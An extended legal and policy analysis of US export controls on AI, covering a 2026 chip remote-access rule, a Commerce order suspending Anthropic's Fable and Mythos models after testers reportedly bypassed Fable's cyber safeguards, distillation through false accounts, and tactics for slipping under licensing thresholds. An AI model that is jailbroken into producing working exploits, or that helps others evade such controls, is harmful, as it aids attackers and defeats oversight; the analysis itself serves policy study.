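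Under the new § 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, servers, or related software and technology needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the items to give "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by refusing to ask who the data centre's customers are.

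The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. Under the EAR, changing an item's end use within a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer. BIS can therefore treat it as a transfer when a data centre starts serving a large Chinese customer, even though the chips haven't moved. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the control binds any company that has the chips, even one that took no part in the original sale. A server maker also can't avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product in which they are only a small part of the value.

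"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and its B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The cluster that Aolani was reportedly building for ByteDance would have more than 100 times the threshold TPP.

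BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it doesn't consider them a comparable security threat. The exclusion spares a lot of ordinary business, but it is hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models, and ByteDance does both. Switching from one to the other could require a licence, but only if the data centre knew about it.

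The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

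The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, even in part or through other companies. This inquiry is broader than the licensing test. For example, a Singaporean company in which Chinese investors own 30 per cent may have neither a Chinese headquarters nor a Chinese parent, but the data centre still has to find out about the investors.

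### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs a data centre in Johor with 4,000 H100s that it bought in 2025. The hypothetical Beijing laboratory has rented 1,000 of them since spring 2026, and the other tenants are Malaysian. The table shows how the end-use control would apply to this lease and to some alternatives.

| Arrangement | TPP for Chinese companies | Licence needed for this use? |
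|---|---|---|
| The laboratory keeps its 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | Yes |
| The laboratory's Singaporean subsidiary rents them instead | 15.8 million | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in China |
| The laboratory cuts back to 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| It cuts back to 700, and another Chinese company rents 100 | 12.6 million | Probably, because BIS seems to count such customers together |
| It rents 500 in Johor and 500 in an unconnected data centre | 7.9 million at each | No |
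| It rents the same chips, but the two data centres share work as one system | 15.8 million | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 only to recommend products | 15.8 million | No |

Because the lease began before the rule, the Malaysian company has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions", a threat to cut off its supply of new chips. For a growing data centre, that may be worse than a fine. Morrison Foerster says BIS also made contestable claims about the legal status of similar earlier arrangements, so the company's lawyers may not want to assume that everything before November was lawful.

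The deadline is tight because the company must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, and a disputed application could take 90 days or more just to reach the President. A company that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

If the company also wants to buy 500 B200s for a Malaysian bank, the exporter needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five added countries. If the data centre had an American parent, the exporter could send those chips without a licence and report them each month instead. But American ownership wouldn't help with the Beijing laboratory, because that exemption applies only to the licence requirement based on destination.

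The result would be different again if the laboratory rented its 1,000 H100s in Virginia. Those chips have never left the United States, and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country, so the new control appears not to cover the rental. This is the main legal drawback of regulating the chip instead of the service. The House committee wanted BIS to cover American cloud providers separately, by limiting what US persons may do, and the Remote Access Security Act would also give BIS authority to cover them.

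### A company that only sends prompts

The November rule does almost nothing to stop a Chinese company that only queries an American model. If the developer runs the model on servers in the United States, no chip is exported. If the developer uses a data centre in Malaysia, the government could argue that the Chinese company has "indirect access" to the chips there, because they produce the answers it receives. But the rule would apply only if the developer knew it was serving a Chinese company, and the Beijing laboratory hides its identity by using false accounts.

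The amount of computing would often be too small to reach the threshold anyway. The highest estimate for all the exchanges in Anthropic's February report was 400 billion tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10²² operations to produce that many. Running at a tenth of their top speed, 750 H100s could do that in less than two weeks. Spread over several months, the same work would occupy far fewer chips than the threshold allows. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, and a larger one would need proportionately more computing, but the total was also split among three laboratories.

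The rule matters more once the laboratory has collected the answers and needs chips for training, but the threshold still permits a lot of training. If 750 H100s run at 40 per cent of their top speed, they can train a model with 100 billion active parameters on all 400 billion tokens in about nine days. They would need a little over four months for the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the base model of DeepSeek's R1. A laboratory that already has a base model could therefore distil an American model without renting enough chips to need a licence.

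Someone with stolen weights could use just as many chips. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so a Chinese company could run more than 40 copies in one Malaysian data centre and remain below the threshold. The company could use those copies for its own research, though they wouldn't be enough to serve the whole Chinese market.

The limit may matter for a company that wants to train the largest models from scratch or experiment on a large scale, as Zhipu's and Moonshot's reported fears about their next releases suggest. BIS aimed the rule at that kind of use, writing that it would make training advanced models harder for Chinese companies. It mentioned "algorithmic theft" only as one of the threats that an advanced model might support, along with cyber-espionage and disinformation.

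### A rule that BIS says others wrote

The Commerce Department normally takes responsibility for its own export rules, even when other departments have pressed for them. This time its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the National Security Council and the Treasury Department. (Federal documents have used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI since an executive order in September 2026.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

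The statement came during a public quarrel. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just criticised Commerce over the delayed listing of Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension on the day BIS issued the rule, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump said he understood both sides.

It is unclear how literally to take the claim about authorship. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process as saying that Commerce was finalising such a rule, and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Commerce may have prepared a draft that the Treasury and the White House then rewrote. BIS may also have wanted Beijing, or American chip companies, to blame someone else.

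Who wrote the rule probably doesn't affect its validity. BIS issued it under its own authority, and ECRA exempts most export rules from the usual public notice requirements and from ordinary court review. Commerce relied on that statute to put the 132-page rule into force without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

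It could matter a great deal for licensing, though. The Treasury has no seat on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, so it won't vote on the applications that its rule produces. Commerce will receive them, chair the committees that settle disputes, and decide how quickly to act. If Commerce had doubts about the rule, case-by-case review would allow it to approve most applications, or leave them pending until the tenants went elsewhere.

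### Reactions in Asia

China objected the day after BIS issued the rule. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)), though neither ministry specified any.

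Malaysia has more immediate reasons to worry. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of all investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. On 13 November, before the rule appeared, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped as the industry waited for American restrictions.

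Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, found investors in Johor more selective but still interested. A property consultant told him that projects with mostly Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply, could struggle to raise money. A former manager of a Malaysian project, now in Shanghai, thought that up to half of the capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never be built. He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and some of that capacity may have been speculative from the start. Data centres that mainly host social media or online shops may lose little.

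The Malaysian government cooperated, within limits. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data centres should comply. He also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 approved projects once he had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia told operators not to host or provide services to them.

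On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The November rule imposes neither condition, since it concerns who uses advanced chips and where exporters send them. He therefore left open how far Malaysia would go in checking the tenants of its data centres.

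### Can the rule be enforced?

Johari raised a practical objection on the same day, asking parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysian customs officers and regulators don't have complete records of Nvidia's customers in the country, so he asked the United States for a list.

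BIS will soon have most of this information for new shipments, because exporters must now apply for a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, or report monthly if the recipient is American. For older shipments, it can ask the seller, as it did in May 2025 when it requested Nvidia's records on Megaspeed. Licensing information is generally confidential under ECRA, but the government can release it when that is in the national interest, and helping Malaysia enforce an American rule seems to qualify. So Johari's problem looks solvable if the US government is willing to share what it has.

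But a list of importers wouldn't show who is using the chips. An inspector can count the servers in Johor, but he can't tell from the machines whether the user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The tenant may be a new Singaporean company whose owner on paper is a local lawyer. Renting through false companies is harder than opening false accounts with an AI developer, because a lease for 1,000 chips costs millions of dollars and leaves a record of contracts and payments. But the method is similar, and a data centre operator that wants the rent has less reason than Anthropic to check its customers closely.

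The threshold also gives tenants a legal way to avoid detection. A Chinese company can rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. It can't easily train one very large model across them, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it can run separate experiments or fine-tune several smaller models. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the test for linked data centres to be important topics in industry comments.

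The best reply to these objections is that data centres depend on future supplies of chips. A company that hides a Chinese tenant risks losing access to the next generation, and its lenders know this. The caution among Malaysia's investors already suggests that the threat can work even if BIS doesn't catch every violator. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

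The threat's value depends on the government's willingness to carry it out, and the Megaspeed case is not encouraging. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted by ABC News. Its agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months later, which is enough time for a Chinese laboratory to train and release several models.

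## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The November rule on remote access barely restricts a company that only sends prompts. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had tried to restrict prompts directly. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to a running model. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

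### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked potentially harmful cybersecurity requests along with many harmless ones. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

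Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way round Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Bessent. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed.

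Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the "is informed" letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

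Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

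Anthropic could have applied for licences, which typically took BIS about two months to process in 2025. If the departments had disagreed, the Operating Committee might have decided the applications by majority vote, because Lutnick's letter treated the models as emerging technology. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Fable remained unavailable. Mythos had weaker safeguards than Fable, but Commerce could list its users by name, which nobody could do for a product sold to the public.

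Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks before they cause harm;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

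Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### Why Commerce acted

The government has never published its reasons for the order. Its position is known from officials' remarks and from an account by David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI. Alan Rozenshtein presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's.

| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
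|---|---|---|
| What testers found | Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos through Fable | One narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws |
| How serious it was | It could make a cyber weapon operable | It turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| What happened before the letter | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused | The government gave only spoken evidence and no details of its concern |
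| What the order was based on | The government's own evaluation of the risk | Probably a misunderstanding of a single report |

The claim about five other companies comes from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The claim about an official evaluation comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

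Anthropic's account is more detailed and easier to test. In one case, Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, keeping Fable from Chinese users did not deny them this ability, since a Chinese company already offered a model that had it. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back, and outsiders haven't seen the Amazon report, but the government has had months to publish contrary evidence and apparently hasn't.

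Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused ordinary coding requests more often. Training the filter doesn't show that the original flaw was dangerous, because Anthropic had good reason to address even a trivial complaint while its main product was offline.

Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which is hard to explain on technical grounds but doesn't prove retaliation.

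One report ties the order to model theft. Hoefer describes a single-source account that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group would distil or reverse-engineer the model. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

The way the dispute ended suggests distillation wasn't the main concern. None of the three reported conditions mentions it, though reports of malicious activity could include it. The new filter wouldn't stop a distiller, who can learn a lot from answers to harmless programming questions. If officials had mainly feared distillation, they would probably have asked for limits on bulk use or better checks on customers. The fear was still reasonable. Three weeks after Fable's return, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling it.

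### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order easily.

Section 744.22 of the EAR concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under paragraph (b), BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a user. The provision covers any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce didn't need an ECCN for the models, which mattered because the only ECCN ever written for model weights was not being enforced.

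But the order covered far more than the military intelligence services of a few countries. A Canadian programmer writing software for law firms needed a licence too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that public information about the models' offensive abilities gives the risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that BIS normally uses such letters for exports to particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment.

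Commerce's best answer is that it couldn't have limited the order by country effectively. Anthropic had already reported that Chinese laboratories reached its models through resellers and thousands of false accounts. An order limited to users in China would have stopped only those who disclosed their location. This is a good argument for some restriction beyond China, but it doesn't explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, whose identities the company knew.

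The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technology that is essential to national security. The statute cites notifying an exporter as an example of such a control, so Commerce can legitimately use the power by letter. But Congress limited the power to technology that the government has first identified through a process involving several departments and public comment.

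Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. Kessler partly answered in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, because "is informed" letters don't require the approval of State, Defense and Energy. That may be true of letters under the EAR in general, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce could use this power without the earlier steps.

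### Is a model controlled technology?

Even with a valid legal ground, Commerce can license only the export of an item, and the clearest candidate for that item is the model's weights. A closed model's weights are in the United States and unpublished, so they are subject to the EAR. BIS had already classified some as technology in 2025.

The order, however, named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that Lutnick didn't identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, when the word couldn't have meant AI models of this kind.

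This objection probably does not defeat the order. A model consists mostly of its weights, so a court could read the order as covering them and the software that runs them. But to apply the order to foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needs at least part of the model to count as technology or source code, because the deemed-export rule covers only those.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might be exempt under the exclusion for published software, since so many people use Fable. That argument seems unlikely to work, because the exclusion is for material that people can obtain and pass on, and Anthropic let the public use Fable without giving anyone a copy.

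### Is an answer a release?

Whether anyone exports the model by using it is a harder problem for Commerce. The answer depends on who has access and to what.

| Situation | Best argument that it is an export | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies Fable's weights to a server in Dublin | An item leaves the country | Strong |
| An Indian engineer at Anthropic in California works directly with the weights | Release of technology to a foreign person | Strong, if weights are technology |
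| A French student in Boston asks Fable about Hegel | Release of the model through its answers | Weak |
| A developer in Toronto asks Fable to tidy up some code | The answer leaves the country | Weak as a transfer of the model; the code is an item but normally needs no licence |
| A user abroad tricks Fable into writing a working exploit | The answer is itself controlled software or technology | Plausible, depending on the exploit |

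The order was therefore easiest to justify where it was least useful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that a control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick exempted these researchers in his letter of 26 June, but only for Mythos.

The government's past statements count against it in the case of ordinary users. BIS had long told exporters that using a program over the internet isn't an export if the customer receives no code or controlled technology, and in 2016 it said that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that the advisory opinions on cloud computing were still on BIS's website in June. An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but it is in a weaker position when it does so in a private letter, without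 giving reasons, while its old advice is still public.

Opponents of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January to give BIS power over remote access. They argue that BIS would not need the bill if it already had that power. The bill gives this argument some support but does not settle it, because the House sometimes passes bills to remove doubt, and the view of one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

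### Does distillation turn access into a transfer?

Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to a release because a user can distil it. Someone who collects enough of the model's answers acquires much of what makes it valuable, even without obtaining the weights.

Harvard Law Review replies by comparing a model's answers to object code. An American company can give a foreign employee in the United States a program's object code without making a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer could work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, answering a prompt shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

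The analogy is good, and in one respect the case against Commerce is stronger than it suggests. A person with object code has the whole working program, whereas a Fable user has only some answers and can distil only an imitation from them. But the exemption for object code applies only to deemed exports. Sending the same code to Beijing is an ordinary export, so the analogy helps Anthropic more with the student in Boston than with a laboratory in China.

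Commerce could also point to actual distillation, since Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies, but this supports a much narrower rule than the one Commerce imposed. A release would happen, if at all, when a customer had collected enough answers to reproduce some ability of the model. The government could then require a licence for customers who send more than a certain number of prompts or who want to train a competing model, and the student asking about Hegel would not need one.

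I.e., a theory based on distillation has to distinguish between customers by what they collect, and Lutnick's order distinguished between them only by nationality.

### Single answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein's alternative is that a single answer can itself be technology. If the EAR cover software for cyberattacks, an answer that explains how to build or use that software might qualify. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer and nobody needs to show that it reveals anything about the model.

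This theory explains the government's interest in jailbreaks. If Fable's filters worked, it would rarely give a controlled answer and there would be nothing to license, but if they failed, any foreign user might obtain one. The legal dispute then depends on the facts about the Amazon report, on which the two sides disagree.

The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone develop. It also objects that answers Fable hasn't yet generated are at most something users could potentially obtain, which BIS has said is not a release. Commerce would have to defend the order as a precaution, arguing that nobody can license each answer separately while the model is producing it.

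BIS also has a rule on intrusion software, first issued in 2021, with a broad exception for legitimate cybersecurity work. An answer that finds a flaw so that an engineer can repair it may not need a licence. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique produced only this kind of help.

More basically, the legal theory that best supports the order would do little to prevent model theft by distillation. It covers only answers that would be dangerous in their own right, and a distiller mostly wants answers that aren't. The hypothetical Beijing laboratory could collect several million explanations of ordinary programming problems without receiving any controlled technology.

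### The best case for Commerce

A government lawyer would probably start with Anthropic's own description of Mythos and leave distillation aside. The company says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with filters in front of it. When a credible tester reports a way through the filters, the government must assume that foreign intelligence services may find it too.

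The lawyer could then argue that BIS's old advice on cloud computing does not apply to Mythos. A customer who rents a simulation program supplies the measurements and gets back a calculation, whereas a Mythos customer can get a working exploit without any expertise. Getting an exploit this way looks much more like buying technical knowledge, which export law has always covered.

The case for the suspension also rests on speed. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the view that a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because officials can stop the possible export first and settle the technical merits later. Nobody can take back an exploit once a user has saved it. Interim controls exist for such cases, and this one lasted less than three weeks.

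I think this would justify asking a court for some patience with a short suspension of dangerous cyber functions.

 It is a much weaker justification for treating every answer to every foreigner as an export.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, covers more kinds of transactions than ECRA does, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the Act's Berman Amendment bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. Anyone who, like CNAS, wants the President to stop distillation with an order under the Act has to deal with that objection.

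### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic obeyed the order and didn't sue, but one of its customers did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, asking the judge to set the order aside. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada.

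Legion made several arguments:

- Answering a prompt isn't a release under ECRA or the EAR.
- No export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.
- If the government relies on emergency powers instead, the Berman Amendment protects the models' answers.
- Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance.

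The argument about classification is the weakest, because section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. The argument about release is much stronger. The major questions doctrine is harder to predict. Rasser considers it the most consequential part of the case, since it was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. Commerce can reply that Congress gave it clear power over exports of technology, and that the dispute is only about what counts as an export.

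ECRA exempts most export decisions from ordinary court review, so Legion would probably have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers, not just that it acted unreasonably.

Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling on the order seems to have become public by early December 2026. The government could ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, since Legion's developers can use Fable again. Legion could answer that Lutnick expressly kept the right to restore the controls, so the same harm could recur. The government ended Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules in a similar way, by relaxing them before a final decision.

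### What the order left behind

Because no court ruled, the order is not a legal precedent. It bound only Anthropic, and Commerce hasn't published a rule that adopts the order's reasoning. Other developers can still rely on the older advice that remote use of software isn't an export, though they now know Commerce may disagree.

The practical effect is larger. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that AI developers have now learned that BIS can restrict who gets their models if they don't cooperate. He meant cooperation with an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. His remark makes the scheme less voluntary, because it suggests that companies that stay out may face restrictions.

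OpenAI had already accepted restrictions without a public order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't optimal.

No later letter restricting access to a model seems to have become public, but BIS doesn't publish such letters and a company might not disclose one. Commerce apparently didn't restore the controls on Fable in July, when the White House accused Moonshot of distilling it. The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November requires licences for chips, not for the use of models. If the government were confident that access to a model is an export, it could have said so in that rule. BIS may have had other reasons for leaving models out, but the omission suggests that the June theory hasn't become settled policy.

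Businesses can't wait for that to become clear. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every product and internal tool that calls a frontier model and work out which foreign employees have access. A sales program, for example, may send prompts to Fable without its users knowing.

### Arguments over a published standard

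Most commentators on the order wanted the government to publish a standard for when it will restrict a model. They disagreed about what the standard should measure and who should write it.

Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools do, and restricting any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other tools have it too. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, Fable would easily avoid restriction under the first approach, because eight other models could do the same thing, but it might be restricted under the second. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously but warns that it could cover nearly every frontier model. It is also easier to administer, so officials may gradually adopt it without deciding to.

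Anthropic favours something close to the first. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The company also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A common scale would have shown which facts mattered in the June dispute, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself, because the two sides disagreed about what the testers had found.

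Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency instead of leaving the scoring to industry. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim, could then order a temporary remedy, and would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. The 18-day June shutdown would have fitted within the 30-day limit, but under his plan the government would have had milder options and would have had to give reasons. The plan would also need staff, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he would build on, has about 30.

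BIS could publish a standard sooner under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items BIS hasn't yet classified elsewhere, once officials have identified the technical features that worry them. Every developer could then see whether the control covered its model. This would improve on private letters, but it wouldn't settle whether answering a prompt counts as exporting the model.

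One argument against a published standard is that it is less flexible than a private letter, which lets officials act on classified evidence within a day. A fixed threshold can go out of date quickly, as the 2025 threshold for model weights did, and developers who know it may be able to stay just below it. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on model releases.

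Those advantages are real in an emergency, but they don't require officials to keep the criteria secret afterwards. A standard also doesn't have to depend on a single number. BIS could publish which capabilities concern it and what evidence it expects, while keeping the power to act quickly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sensibly adds that no standard should require a model to be impossible to jailbreak, because no developer could meet it.

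In a more pessimistic article published by CSIS, the former export official William Reinsch does not expect strict controls, loose controls or technical patches to work for long. He would rather the United States concentrate on staying ahead. Even so, a developer would be better off knowing which risks could lead the government to shut down its model.

These proposals mostly concern what a model might help an attacker do. They would need to add a standard for distillation, where each answer can be harmless and the damage comes from collecting millions of them. That standard would have to specify how much one customer can collect and what a developer must do to find out whether a thousand accounts belong to the same customer.

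## Enforcement against thieves and false accounts

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets for use in China. The prosecution did not rely on export law. The case shows how much evidence a developer can collect against an insider, but a developer has much less against an unknown customer.

### What Ding took and how Google found him

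Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He changed the format of the files first, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines and network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The trade secrets in the indictment don't include any model's weights, so a rival couldn't have run Google's Gemini with these files. But it could have learned a lot from them about building a data centre to train a similar model.

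Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. A Zhisuan document described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google did not notice Ding's uploads until 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China.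 The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### The verdict and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the jury heard that he had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and hoped to work with two state-controlled entities. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

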